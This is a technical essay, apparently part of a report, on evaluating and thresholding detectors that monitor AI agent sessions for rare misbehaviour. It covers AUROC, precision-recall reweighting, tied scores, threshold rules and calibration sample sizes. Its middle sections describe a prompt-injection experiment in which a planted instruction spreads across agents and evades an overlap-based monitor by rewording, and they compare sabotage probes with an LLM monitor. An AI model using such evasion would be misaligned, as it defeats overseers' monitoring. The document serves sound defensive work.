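One remedy is the partial AUROC, which measures the area only where the false-positive rate is low. Dividing it by the width of that range gives the average recall over the range. With the false-positive rate limited to 0.08%, the detector that ranks 80% of its positives above every negative scores about 0.80, and the one that ranks a tenth of its negatives above every positive scores zero. Brabec and Machlica recommend this calculation for anyone who has to report an area.

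A researcher can also keep the whole curve but give more weight to the left side, where the false-positive rate is low. Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee (2025) do this in *Beyond Easy Wins* for detectors of AI-written text, where a false positive may mean accusing an honest student of cheating. They halve the weight for every five-percentage-point increase in the false-positive rate, a figure they chose because researchers in their field commonly report recall at a false-positive rate below 5%.

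For rare behaviours, that weighting still puts far too much weight on high false-positive rates. Half of the total weight falls on rates above 5%, and only 1.4% on rates below 0.1%. To put half the weight below 0.1%, the weight would have to halve with every 0.1 percentage point increase in the false-positive rate. Anyone who reports a weighted or partial AUROC should therefore use the base rate and the precision they want to choose the range of false-positive rates, and state that range.

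A partial AUROC can still mislead, because it averages over operating points the company won't use. A detector with 90% recall in half of the range of false-positive rates and 30% in the other half gets the same value as one with 60% throughout. If the company has decided which false-positive rate it can accept, the recall at that rate is more informative.

### The case for precision-recall curves

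Many researchers prefer to plot precision against recall. From such a plot, the company could read off the precision at its target recall of 80%, if the test set has the right base rate.

Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, argue that precision-recall curves are more informative when negatives greatly outnumber positives. In their cancer detection example, two algorithms have similar ROC curves that look close to ideal, but the precision-recall curves show that both algorithms have a lot of room for improvement and that one is clearly better. A large change in the number of false positives barely moves the ROC curve, because the curve plots the false positive rate, which is that number divided by the huge number of negatives.

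In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) attribute the problem to how people interpret specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate. The company's detector has a specificity of 99%, but 93% of its alerts are false. It's easy to misread the 99% as meaning that an alert is almost certainly correct.

However, Davis and Goadrich also prove that, on a given test set, every point on a detector's ROC curve corresponds to a point on its precision-recall curve, and vice versa, except at zero recall. One detector's ROC curve is at least as high as another's everywhere if and only if the same is true of their precision-recall curves. This is because two detectors with the same recall have the same number of correct flags, so the one with fewer false flags has both a lower false-positive rate and a higher precision. A detector can therefore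 look better on one plot and worse on the other only when the curves cross.

When two detectors' curves cross, the one with the lower AUROC can have a much larger area under its precision-recall curve. Davis and Goadrich constructed two detectors for a data set of 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. The first, which ranks more than half of the positives very high, has an AUROC of 0.813, compared with 0.875 for the second. But the area under its precision-recall curve is 0.514, compared with 0.038 for the second. A detector with no information would have an area of about 0.01, the share of positives in the data. A company looking for an alarm would almost certainly want the first detector.

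The area under a precision-recall curve is also easy to miscalculate, because joining the points with straight lines gives the wrong precision between them. Suppose one threshold gives 5 correct flags and 5 false ones, and a lower threshold gives 10 correct and 30 false. If the company tossed a coin for each session to decide which threshold to apply, it would get on average 7.5 correct flags and 17.5 false ones, a precision of 30%. A straight line between the two points on the precision-recall plot would give 37.5% at the same recall. On an ROC plot, the straight line is correct. In an extreme example from Davis and Goadrich, with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, drawing straight lines gives an area of 0.50 when the correct value is 0.031.

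### The case against a general preference

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the common claim that the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, is the better measure whenever positives are rare. They start by writing the two areas in similar form. Take each positive in turn, set the threshold at its score, and average the results over all positives:

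AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − average of [(1 − π) · FPR / alert rate]

The alert rate is the share of all cases that score above the threshold. The expression in square brackets is the share of alerts that are false, so the AUPRC is the average precision. Dividing by the alert rate gives more weight to false positives near the top of the ranking.

For example, a test set might have two positives, ranked 2nd and 101st, and 1,000 negatives. Swapping either positive with the negative directly above it raises the AUROC by 1/2,000, or 0.0005. The AUPRC rises by 0.25 for the swap at the top, but by only about 0.0001 for the one further down.

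McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the AUROC and the AUPRC should depend on which mistakes matter, and that the rarity of positives doesn't settle it. They recommend the AUROC for comparing models when nobody knows how people will use them. They also recommend it when missed cases are very harmful, as in cancer screening, because the threshold will then be low and mistakes at the top of the ranking won't affect which cases the test misses. They recommend the AUPRC when false positives do much more harm than misses and fairness between groups is not a concern.

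They worry that selecting models by AUPRC is unfair because it tends to favour improvements for groups in which positives are more common. In a simulation, they gave one group a base rate of 5% and another 1%, and repeatedly picked whichever random change to the scores raised the overall AUPRC the most. The detector got better for the first group and slightly worse for the second. When they picked changes by AUROC, it improved for both. On four real data sets, the effect was mild and not entirely consistent, though it was larger where the groups' base rates differed more.

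A company that monitors agents could have the same problem. If misbehaviour is five times as common in coding sessions as in customer service, choosing a detector by its AUPRC could favour the one that works best on code, and misbehaviour in customer service might go unnoticed. The company could guard against this by checking recall separately for each kind of session.

McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers, partly with a language model, to find where the claim came from. They found 424 papers that made the claim. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it. The most common citation was Davis and Goadrich, who recommended the precision-recall curve but never said that the area under it was better than the AUROC.

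The preference for the AUPRC persists despite this criticism. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which proposes a new classifier for rare positives, cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for the view that the AUPRC is more informative. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a review of metrics, repeats the more defensible claim that the precision-recall curve is often more informative when the classes are very unequal in size.

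McDermott and colleagues are right that rarity alone doesn't decide which metric to use. But their advice to use the AUROC when misses are serious doesn't suit the company. It assumes a low threshold, which would flag more of the company's million sessions than it could review. Suppose a new version of a detector improves on a tenth of the positives, so that 5% of negatives outscore them instead of 50%. The AUROC rises noticeably, by 0.045, but at any false-positive rate low enough for the company to review every flagged session, the detector misses exactly the same sessions as before.

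They also reply to the complaint that the AUROC looks misleadingly high when positives are rare. They argue that it only has to rank models correctly, so its size doesn't matter. That is reasonable for choosing between two detectors, but the company also has to decide whether the better one is good enough to use, and that decision depends heavily on how high the AUROC is.

### Reweighting to a stated base rate

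Another weakness of the AUPRC is that it depends on the share of positives in the test set. A detector with no information scores about 0.5 on a balanced test set and 0.001 at the company's base rate.

Large differences in AUPRC between detectors can shrink on a balanced test set. The detector that ranks 80% of positives above every negative and the one that ranks 10% of negatives above every positive both have an AUROC of 0.90. Their AUPRCs are 0.94 and 0.76 on a balanced test set, but 0.80 and 0.005 at a base rate of 0.1%. AUPRC does distinguish the two detectors, but someone who saw only the balanced results would think the second was fairly good, when it is useless as an alarm for rare behaviour.

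Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, describe this problem in a fraud detection system. The AUPRC and the share of fraudulent transactions fell over the same period, so nobody could tell from the AUPRC whether the detector had become worse or fraud had become rarer.

Their solution is to choose a reference base rate, π₀, and give each false positive the weight it would have at that rate. If the test set has a base rate of π, the reweighted precision is

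true positives / (true positives + w × false positives), with w = [π / (1 − π)] × [(1 − π₀) / π₀].

On the company's balanced test set, the detector had 800 true positives and 10 false positives. For a reference rate of 0.1%, w is 999, since each negative in the test set stands for 999 in deployment. The reweighted precision is 800 / (800 + 9,990), or 7.4%, the same as on the million real sessions. Repeating this calculation at every threshold gives the precision-recall curve and the AUPRC for that base rate.

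The method has worked well when checked. Using credit card data in which 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent, Siblini and colleagues compared it with the older approach of randomly discarding test cases until the proportions are right. Averaged over 1,000 random draws, the older approach gave nearly the same results. Williams used the same relationship to predict, from a balanced test set, the precision-recall curve for a test set with one positive per ten negatives. His prediction closely matched the actual curve.

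Reweighting changes only the proportions of positives and negatives, though, so it can't correct for test negatives that are easier than those in deployment. It also magnifies sampling error. In the company's test set, one more false positive would count as 999 false positives and lower the estimated precision from 7.4% to 6.8%. If the detector had no false positives on the test set, the reweighted precision would be an implausible 100% at any base rate.

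The choice of π₀ also affects which detector seems best. Siblini and colleagues ranked 30 models on each of more than 600 data sets using several metrics. The metrics mostly gave similar rankings when the classes were fairly balanced, but often gave different ones on the four data sets with a base rate below 1%. On those four, an AUPRC reweighted to a base rate of 50% ranked models more like the AUROC than like the ordinary AUPRC. Four data sets aren't many, but the result makes sense because, at a reference rate of 50%, false positives count for as little as they do in an ROC curve.

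For a detector about to go into use, Siblini and colleagues suggest setting π₀ to the lowest expected base rate to see the worst case. The company could also try several values. At base rates of 0.063% and 0.135%, the two rates of serious flags from OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, its detector would have a precision of 4.8% and 9.8%. Brabec and Machlica, who give an equivalent formula, suggest plotting precision against the base rate.

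In *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, Flach and Kull (2015) rescale precision and recall to produce an alternative to both kinds of curve that has some of the convenient properties of an ROC curve, such as straight lines between points. Williams shows that the rescaled precision is 1 − FPR / recall, so it doesn't depend on the base rate, which makes it a poor guide for the company. Its current detector would score 0.9875, and one with a precision of 50% would score 0.999. Siblini and colleagues likewise found the area under these curves hardly usable when positives are extremely rare, because nearly all the values are close to 1.

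The AUROC and AUPRC are useful only for comparing detectors. The AUROC shows which of two detectors ranks cases better overall, and the AUPRC, at a realistic base rate, shows which has the higher precision averaged over all levels of recall. Neither gives the precision at 80% recall, which the company can read directly from the reweighted curve.

### Why an area doesn't give a threshold

After choosing a detector, the company still needs a threshold, and it cannot get one from either area. Replacing every score with its square root would keep the cases in the same order, so both curves and both areas would stay the same, but a threshold of 0.25 would have to become 0.5. The company has to use the scores to find the threshold that gives the operating point it wants.

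Some researchers set a detector's operating point at the threshold that maximises a metric, which may give surprising results when positives are rare. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (Holzmann and Klar, 2024) tests this with simulated data from two normal distributions, changing only the base rate. The metrics are two versions of the F-score, one giving more weight to recall and the other to precision, and the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures the correlation between the flags and the true labels.

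| Metric maximised | Recall at a base rate of 30% | Recall at a base rate of 1% |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| F-score with more weight on recall | 87% | 43% |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 77% | 32% |
| F-score with more weight on precision | 61% | 18% |

Holzmann and Klar see this as a defect and propose modified metrics that keep recall higher. One could also defend the original results, since each additional correct flag brings more false alarms when positives are rare. But a company that wants to catch 80% of bad sessions should set that target directly, because maximising an F-score could leave it catching 40% or fewer.

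Other threshold rules have similar side effects. Most of the methods that *VAE-Inf* compares come without a threshold, so it flags as many of the top-scoring cases as there are positives, such as the top 0.17% on a set of credit card transactions. This makes precision and recall equal, so the evaluation would not show that a detector could reach 80% recall at 40% precision.

An evaluation can also fix the precision and measure the recall. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) uses a measure based on the highest recall a detector can reach while the share of false alarms among its flags stays below a limit. This would suit a company whose reviewers will tolerate at most one false alert for every correct one.

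Davis and Goadrich, like Gao, recommend choosing the threshold on data separate from the test set, whatever the target recall. If the company chose it on the test set, it would be picking the threshold that happened to look best there.

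## Choosing a threshold when most scores lie near zero

When the company plots its detector's scores, it will probably see one tall bar next to zero and almost nothing elsewhere. This may be fine, since accurate probabilities of a rare event are bound to be small. But rounding or a coarse rating scale may also have turned many different scores into exact zeros, or the detector may be missing many of the positives. A change of scale makes small probabilities easier to work with, and finer scores can sometimes break ties, but no threshold can separate positives from ordinary sessions if the detector scores them alike.

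### Honest probabilities are small

Scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 2% of sessions scored 0.02 contain the behaviour. Over the company's million sessions, calibrated scores add up to about 1,000, the number of positives. At most about 2,000 sessions can therefore score 0.5 or higher, and usually far fewer do.

Take the detector with an AUROC of 0.95 from the table of normal score distributions. Its positives lie on average d = 2.33 standard deviations above its negatives. If a session's original score is x standard deviations above the negatives' mean, its calibrated score s satisfies

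ln[s / (1 − s)] = d · x − d²/2 + ln[π / (1 − π)].

At a base rate π of 0.1%, the last term is −6.91. A typical positive, at x = d, has log-odds of 2.71 − 6.91 = −4.20, or a probability of 1.5%. A typical negative, at x = 0, has a probability of about 0.007%.

A threshold of 0.5 would catch only 35 of the 1,000 positives, with 18 false alarms. The company has to lower the threshold to 0.0021 to catch 800. But the conversion did not change how the detector ranks the sessions.

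The left side of the formula is called the log-odds. On a plot of probabilities 10 centimetres wide, the typical positive and the typical negative are 1.5 millimetres apart. In log-odds they are at −4.2 and −9.6, with the threshold for 80% recall at −6.2, so the two groups are easy to see. The company should therefore plot and store log-odds, although this doesn't improve the detector.

Recalibrating the scores has the same limitation. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) found that recalibrating with a function that never decreases does little for classifiers that decline to answer when they are unsure, because it rarely changes the order of the scores. Isotonic regression, a common method, can even lose some of the order, because it fits a step function and makes all the scores on one step equal.

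### When different sessions get the same score

Converting scores to log-odds cannot separate sessions that already have the same score. If someone saves the calibrated scores to two decimal places, every score below 0.005 becomes 0.00, including those of 97% of the negatives and 32% of the positives. The company can then catch at most 68% of the positives unless it flags every session.

Number formats can cause the same loss. Many language models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the largest number below 1 is about 0.996. If a program uses this format to compute the probability that a session is safe and then subtracts it from 1, any risk below about 0.2% becomes exactly zero. The threshold for 80% recall is also roughly 0.2%. Saving the log-odds before converting them to a probability avoids this problem.

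Other detectors give only a few different scores. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, note that commercial safety filters often return a category such as low, medium or high, or a whole number from 0 to 7. An eight-point scale allows at most eight thresholds, and if nearly every session gets the lowest rating, those sessions can't be ranked against each other.

Suppose a model judge gives a score of exactly 0 to 99% of negatives and 40% of positives. On the company's million sessions:

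| What the company flags | Positives flagged | Negatives flagged | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Every score above 0 | 600 | 9,990 | 60% | 1% | 5.7% |
| The same, plus half of the zeros at random | 800 | 504,495 | 80% | 50.5% | 0.16% |
| Every score of at least 0 | 1,000 | 999,000 | 100% | 100% | 0.1% |

The judge gives 400 positives the same zero score as most of the negatives, so the only way to catch half of them is to flag about half of all the zeros. This raises recall from 60% to 80%, but it increases the number of alerts from 10,590 to more than 505,000 and adds about 2,470 false alarms for each additional positive. Checking sessions at random from the whole million would produce 999 false alarms per positive. The rate is higher among the zeros because the judge has already picked out most of the bad sessions.

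An ROC plot makes this hard to notice. Plotting software draws a straight line from the point at 60% recall to the top right corner, and the line looks just like the rest of the curve. It passes through 80% recall at a false-positive rate of 50.5%, but the company could reach that point only by flagging zeros at random, because no threshold corresponds to any point between the line's two ends. The AUROC is about 0.795, and a quarter of that comes from counting each tied pair as half correct.

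### Rates read off a line

Reading the rates for a particular threshold off such a line leads to errors. Suppose the judge's lowest score above zero is 0.02. The software lists a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 1% at a threshold of 0.02, and 100% for both at a threshold of 0. No session scores between 0 and 0.02, so a threshold of 0.01 flags the same sessions as 0.02 and has the same rates. Taking the midpoint of the line would instead give a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 50.5%.

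*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) found this mistake in all 21 published configurations of DonkeyRail, a classifier that measures how much of an agent's reply overlaps with the records the agent retrieved. Heavy copying may mean that the agent is passing on an attacker's planted instructions. One configuration, a decision tree with a single split, had a published false-positive rate of 0.500036 at a threshold of 0.5. When Xiao applied the threshold directly, the tree flagged 23 of 1,500 negatives, a rate of 0.015.

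A tree with one split gives only two different scores. The threshold of 0.5 lay between them, so the interpolation returned a value about halfway between 1.5% and 100%. The error was small for a classifier with many different scores. The version that combined three measures of overlap had a published false-positive rate of 2.16% and a true rate of 1.93%. Its AUROC stayed at 0.998 after the recount. Overall, the recount changed the false-positive rate or the recall in all 21 configurations, and the false-positive rate in 19 of them.

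If the software lists every distinct score, interpolation can only overstate the two rates. This made DonkeyRail's single-split tree look far worse than it was. A judge with many tied positives could instead look better than it is to a reader who cares mostly about recall, since it might appear to catch 80% of positives when it catches 60%. The remedy is to apply the threshold to the scores and count the cases it flags.

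With ties, it also matters whether the detector flags scores above the threshold or scores of at least the threshold. In the tied example, with a threshold of 0, the "above" rule flags 10,590 sessions and the "at least" rule flags all one million. A program that searches for the highest threshold with a recall of at least 80% will return 0, and if the company then applies the usual "at least" rule, the detector will flag every session.

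Xiao's procedure shows how to handle this. To set a strict threshold, Xiao scored 192 legitimate replies and set the threshold at the next number above the fourth-highest score that the computer can represent. At most three of the 192 replies, or 1.6%, could then raise an alert. None did for either of the language models Xiao tested, so the four highest scores must have been equal. If the threshold had been the fourth-highest score itself, at least four replies would have raised alerts.

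The order of the file can cause another error. Some programs flag a fixed number of top-ranked sessions and leave tied sessions in file order. If a test file lists its positives first, flagging the top 10,990 sessions in the tied example catches all 1,000 positives, with an apparent precision of 9.1%. Shuffling the file before sorting prevents this.

If rounding caused the ties, the company can go back to the unrounded scores. If the judge's scale is too coarse, the company can ask for a finer one, or run the judge several times with differently worded prompts and average the results. Neither change to the judge will help much if it gives a session 0 because nothing in the transcript looks suspicious. The company then needs a second detector that uses different information, which it can run only on the sessions that scored 0.

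### Positives that score like negatives

A detector can give every session a different score and still rank many positives among the negatives. In Xiao's experiment, an agent read a planted instruction to add seven to a ticket number and pass the procedure on. Xiao then gave the agent's reply to a second agent, and the second agent's reply to a third. The first agent's reply counted as positive if both later agents followed the instruction with new ticket numbers.

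One of these replies had a DonkeyRail score of 0.013. In an earlier round, a reply that started from an encoded version of the instruction scored 0.007. Both passed on a working instruction in words that overlapped little with the source. Many legitimate replies scored above 0.5 because the user had asked for a quotation or for text that followed a template. At a threshold of 0.5, DonkeyRail missed 8 of 19 positives from one model and flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies. A threshold low enough to catch the reply at 0.013 would flag those 70 and every other legitimate reply above 0.013.

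When many negatives score close to the threshold needed for the target recall, a small change in the threshold can greatly change the workload. The detector with an AUROC of 0.95 reaches 80% recall at a threshold of 0.0021, with about 69,000 false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 0.001 raises recall to 88% and false alarms to 122,000. Raising it to 0.005 lowers recall to 68% and false alarms to 32,000. Someone who rounds the threshold to a convenient number could nearly double the reviewers' work without noticing.

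Scores can also change with the wording of the prompt. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, asked seven models whether inputs were safe, using 15 wordings of the same question. For a given input, the probability of "unsafe" had an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30 across wordings. About 40% of the inputs in their two test sets were unsafe, so the scores had more room to vary than they would in ordinary agent traffic. Still, a change a hundred times smaller would be enough to move a score across the company's threshold.

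A detector with a high AUROC on one data set can still produce many false positives on another. *DACTYL* (Thorat and Caines, 2025) tested detectors of AI-written text that had AUROCs above 0.99 on the paper's own test set. In a mock deployment on student essays from other sources, one detector flagged 84% of the AI-written essays and 0.66% of the human ones, while another flagged 86% of the AI-written essays and 91% of the human ones.

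The company can plot the log-odds of labelled positives and negatives separately to find out why its scores lie near zero. If the scores are merely small, the two groups form separate humps. Tied scores form a spike at a single value. If the positives' hump mostly overlaps the negatives', the detector can't tell many of them apart, and the company needs a better detector.

### Correcting a score for the base rate

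Some detectors have the opposite problem and give scores that are far too high for ordinary traffic, often because researchers trained them on equal numbers of positives and negatives. A score of 0.99 from such a detector may be an accurate probability on balanced data, but it overstates the probability when only one session in a thousand is bad.

Bayes' rule gives the correction. The odds that a session is positive are the odds before anyone looks at the score, multiplied by how much more common that score is among positives than among negatives. Changing the base rate changes only the prior odds, so

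corrected odds = [s / (1 − s)] × [π / (1 − π)] × [(1 − π₁) / π₁],

where π₁ is the share of positives in the training data. For balanced training data the last factor is 1. A score of 0.99 has odds of 99 to 1. Multiplying by 1/999 gives 0.099, which is a probability of 9%.

| Score from balanced training | Probability at a base rate of 0.1% |
| ---: | ---: |
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 9% |
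| 0.999 | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 91% |

The correction subtracts 6.91 from the log-odds of every score. A detector trained on realistic proportions needs the same correction if the researcher gave the positives extra weight to balance the classes, because weighting the positives has the same effect as adding copies of them.

The correction keeps the sessions in the same order, so it only changes which number the company should use as a threshold. It also shows that, for a detector trained on balanced data, rounding loses the most information near 1. Rounding to two decimal places turns every score from 0.995 upwards into 1.00, even though these scores correspond to probabilities from 17% to nearly 100%.

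The correction assumes that scores on balanced data match the share of cases that are positive. If only 90% of the balanced cases with a score of 0.99 are positive, the corrected probability is 0.9% instead of 9%. Such overconfidence is common in the raw scores of language models. For a typical wording of the question, Weng and colleagues found that the models' average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points. The company should therefore check on labelled data how often cases with a given score are positive before correcting for the base rate.

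Even well-calibrated probabilities may be useless for ranking. A detector that gives every session a score of 0.001, the company's base rate, is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. Weng and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they chose the wording that gave each model the best probabilities on labelled data. For two of the seven models, this method selected wordings with AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.37, which are worse than chance, because their mistakes were less confident.

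### Six ways to choose a threshold

Choosing the threshold well can greatly improve a classifier's F1 score. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) compares classifiers on an artificial data set with few positives, where the best possible F1 score was 67.5%. With default thresholds, the best classifier reached 58.0%. Tuning the threshold raised two of the classifiers to the optimum, but logistic regression reached only 56.5% because it had ranked the cases badly.

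Commonly used rules lead to very different thresholds. This table applies six of them to the detector with an AUROC of 0.95, assuming calibrated scores and a base rate of 0.1%. Each threshold would minimise the total harm from errors if one missed positive were as bad as the number of false alarms in the last column.

| Rule | Threshold | Recall | False alarms per million sessions | Precision | Implied cost of a miss |
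| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Flag at 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5% | 18 | 66% | 1 |
| Best F1 | 0.10 | 19% | 700 | 22% | 9 |
| False-positive rate of 1% | 0.015 | 50% | 9,990 | 4.8% | 67 |
| Least cost, if a miss costs 100 false alarms | 0.0099 | 57% | 15,700 | 3.5% | 100 |
| Recall of 80% | 0.0021 | 80% | 68,800 | 1.2% | 470 |
| Youden's index | 0.001 | 88% | 122,000 | 0.7% | 999 |

A threshold of 0.5 is right only if the scores are calibrated and a missed positive is no worse than a false alarm. Most companies would consider missing an act of sabotage worse than reading one harmless transcript, so for them 0.5 is too strict on calibrated scores. The same threshold is much more lenient on uncorrected scores from balanced training, where a score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.1%, and the detector raises 122,000 false alarms instead of 18.

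**Youden's index** is recall minus the false-positive rate, and the rule picks the threshold that makes it largest. Since the index doesn't account for the base rate, it gives 1% of the positives (10 sessions) the same weight as 1% of the negatives (9,990 sessions). With calibrated scores from this detector, the threshold equals the base rate, so the rule flags every session with an above-average score. At a base rate of 0.1%, this produces by far the most false alarms of the six rules, though it might be reasonable for a disease that affects a third of the patients in a clinic.

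Maximising F1 seems like a natural compromise between precision and recall. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that, for calibrated scores, the threshold that maximises F1 is half of the best achievable F1. This follows from the definition of F1, which is twice the number of correct flags divided by the number of positives plus the number of flags. Flagging one more session with probability s of being positive adds 2s to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if 2s is greater than the current F1. In the table, the best F1 is 0.20 and the threshold is 0.10.

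F1 cannot exceed 1, so the threshold that maximises it cannot exceed 0.5. *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification* (2019) gives the upper limit on the threshold for other F-scores as 1/(1 + b²), where a larger b gives more weight to recall. For b = 2, the threshold is at most 0.2.

Under this rule, the threshold depends on how well the detector does overall, so a session with a probability of 0.1 might raise an alert in one batch but not in another. If nearly all the other sessions in a large batch have a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is close to 2/3 and the threshold is 1/3. A wave of obvious attacks could therefore raise the threshold and cause the company to miss subtle attacks that it would have caught the week before.

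If a detector has no information, flagging everything gives the best F1, because every calibrated score equals the base rate and each further flag increases the expected F1. At a base rate of 0.1%, this gives an F1 of 0.002 and a million alerts. Lipton and colleagues saw this happen in a program that assigned medical articles subject labels from a list of 26,853. When they chose a threshold for each label to maximise the average F1 over all labels, the program assigned several very rare labels, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the articles. Its F1 for "Platypus" was below 0.0005, but this had little effect on the average over thousands of labels. A company that monitors for dozens of kinds of misbehaviour and reports an average F1 could make the same mistake.

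Choosing the threshold with the best F1 on a finite set of labelled cases can also lead to the opposite extreme, where the detector flags almost nothing, because a single positive that ranks first by luck gives a high F1. The analysis by Lipton and colleagues implies that, for an uninformative detector and a base rate of 0.1%, this remains a serious risk with up to about 999,000 labelled sessions.

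**A fixed false-positive rate** makes the number of false alarms predictable, as long as new traffic resembles the data used to set the threshold. It also makes detectors easy to compare. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage, fixes the rate at 1% and counts how many of an agent's steps each detector flags after the sabotage has begun. The best probe flagged more of these steps than a monitor running on the Kimi K3 model, and the gap was 25 to 28 percentage points for the agent where it was largest.

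A researcher who plans to set the threshold by a fixed false-positive rate should also choose the detector by its recall at that rate. Weng and colleagues set thresholds for a false-positive rate of 5%. When they chose each model's prompt wording for its recall at that rate, the models caught 30.7% of unsafe inputs on average, compared with 17.2% when they chose the wording that gave the best-calibrated probabilities.

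The drawback is that the rule sets no minimum recall. With Xiao's strict threshold, DonkeyRail caught 1 of the 19 positives, compared with 11 at a threshold of 0.5. Tied scores can also make the chosen false-positive rate impossible to reach exactly. If a judge flags 0.4% of negatives at one rating and 3% at the next, a researcher who wants 1% has to accept 0.4% or flag some of the tied cases at random. The judge may then look worse than a probe with finer scores.

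**A fixed recall** suits a company that has decided how much misbehaviour it can accept missing, but the number of false alarms then depends on the detector. At 80% recall, the company's detector in the running example raises 9,990 false alarms, and the one in this table raises 68,800. The rule fails with the tied judge, because the only threshold that reaches 80% recall flags every session. The company should therefore check the number of alerts before adopting such a threshold.

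**The least expected cost** requires the company to state how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Flagging a session with probability s avoids an expected cost of s × (cost of a miss) and adds (1 − s) × (cost of a false alarm). The company should flag it if the first amount is larger, which gives

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the threshold is 1/101, or about 0.0099. Unlike the F1 threshold, this threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, so the other sessions in the batch don't affect whether a session raises an alert.

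With these costs, having no detector would result in 1,000 misses, equivalent to 100,000 false alarms. The least-cost threshold reduces this total to about 59,000, and a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate reduces it to 60,000. A threshold of 0.5 reduces it only to 96,000. The threshold that maximises Youden's index raises it to about 135,000, which is worse than having no detector.

The formula needs calibrated scores. Without them, the company can try each threshold on labelled data and add up the costs, weighting the positives and negatives to match the real base rate. The costs are hard to state, and people may disagree about them by a factor of ten, but every other rule also implies values for them, as the last column of the table shows. A company that insists on 80% recall from this detector is in effect willing to investigate about 470 harmless sessions to avoid missing one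 bad one. If that seems too many, it should accept a lower recall or look for a better detector.

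## How many examples a threshold needs

The company has to choose its threshold using a limited number of labelled sessions, so the recall and false-positive rate it measures will differ from the true ones. It needs enough positives to estimate how much misbehaviour it will catch, and enough negatives to show that false alarms are rare enough. Extra negatives don't make up for a shortage of positives, because recall is the share of positives flagged at the chosen threshold.

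### Few positives make recall uncertain

Suppose the detector catches 16 of 20 positives at a threshold the company fixed beforehand. The measured recall is 80%, but the exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% interval runs from about 56% to 94%. If the true recall were 56%, the detector would catch 16 or more of the 20 only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 94%, the detector would catch 16 or fewer only about 2.5% of the time. On the company's million sessions, the detector might catch from about 560 to 940 of the 1,000 bad sessions.

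The interval narrows slowly as the number of positives grows. The last column shows how many random sessions the company would have to label to find that many positives at a base rate of 0.1%.

| Positives | Caught | Exact 95% interval for recall | Random sessions needed |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 20 | 16 | 56% to 94% | 20,000 |
| 50 | 40 | 66% to 90% | 50,000 |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% | 100,000 |
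| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% | 200,000 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 77% to 82% | 1,000,000 |

If the same 20 positives also determine the threshold, the measured recall isn't evidence. A company that sets the threshold at the fourth-lowest positive score will always flag 17 of the 20, however good or bad the detector is. Across samples of 20, the true recall at that threshold has a mean of 81% and a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. In one sample out of ten, it will be below 66% or above 93%.

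### Proving that false alarms are rare

Uncertainty about the false-positive rate makes precision more uncertain than uncertainty about recall does. With 20 positives and a known false-positive rate of 1%, the interval for recall corresponds to a precision of 5% to 9%. If recall is known to be 80%, but the company has seen 10 false positives among 1,000 negatives, the interval for the false-positive rate is 0.48% to 1.83%, which corresponds to a precision of 4% to 14%.

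Choosing the lowest threshold that keeps the measured false-positive rate within a limit leaves about an even chance that the true rate exceeds it, because a threshold that only just meets the limit on one sample is about as likely to be too low as too high. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested this method on 1,000 simulated data sets with a limit of 5%. The true rate was within the limit for only about half of the thresholds, and cross-validation did no better.

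A safer rule is to flag only sessions that score above every negative in the calibration set, the labelled cases set aside for choosing the threshold. Let α be the highest acceptable false-positive rate, and consider the top α share of all negatives, ranked by score. If even one calibration negative comes from that top share, the threshold is high enough. The rule fails only if all m calibration negatives come from the remaining 1 − α, and the chance of that is (1 − α)^m. To keep this chance at or below δ, the company needs

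m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

For a false-positive rate of 5% and 95% confidence, the company needs 59 negatives, because log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4. For any small false-positive rate α, the number needed at 95% confidence is roughly 3/α.

| False-positive rate to certify | Precision at 80% recall and a 0.1% base rate | Negatives needed for 90% confidence | Negatives needed for 95% confidence |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
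| 5% | 1.6% | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 7.4% | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 44% | 2,302 | 2,995 |
| 0.08% | 50% | about 2,880 | about 3,740 |
| 0.02% | 80% | about 11,500 | about 15,000 |

The company therefore needs about 3,740 negatives to certify the false-positive rate at which half its alerts would be correct. To avoid labelling them all by hand, it can draw about 3,760 sessions at random from real traffic, expecting about four to be positive, and review them from the highest score down until it finds a negative. That session's score sets the threshold. If the reviewer mistakes a harmless session for misbehaviour along the way, the threshold will be too low.

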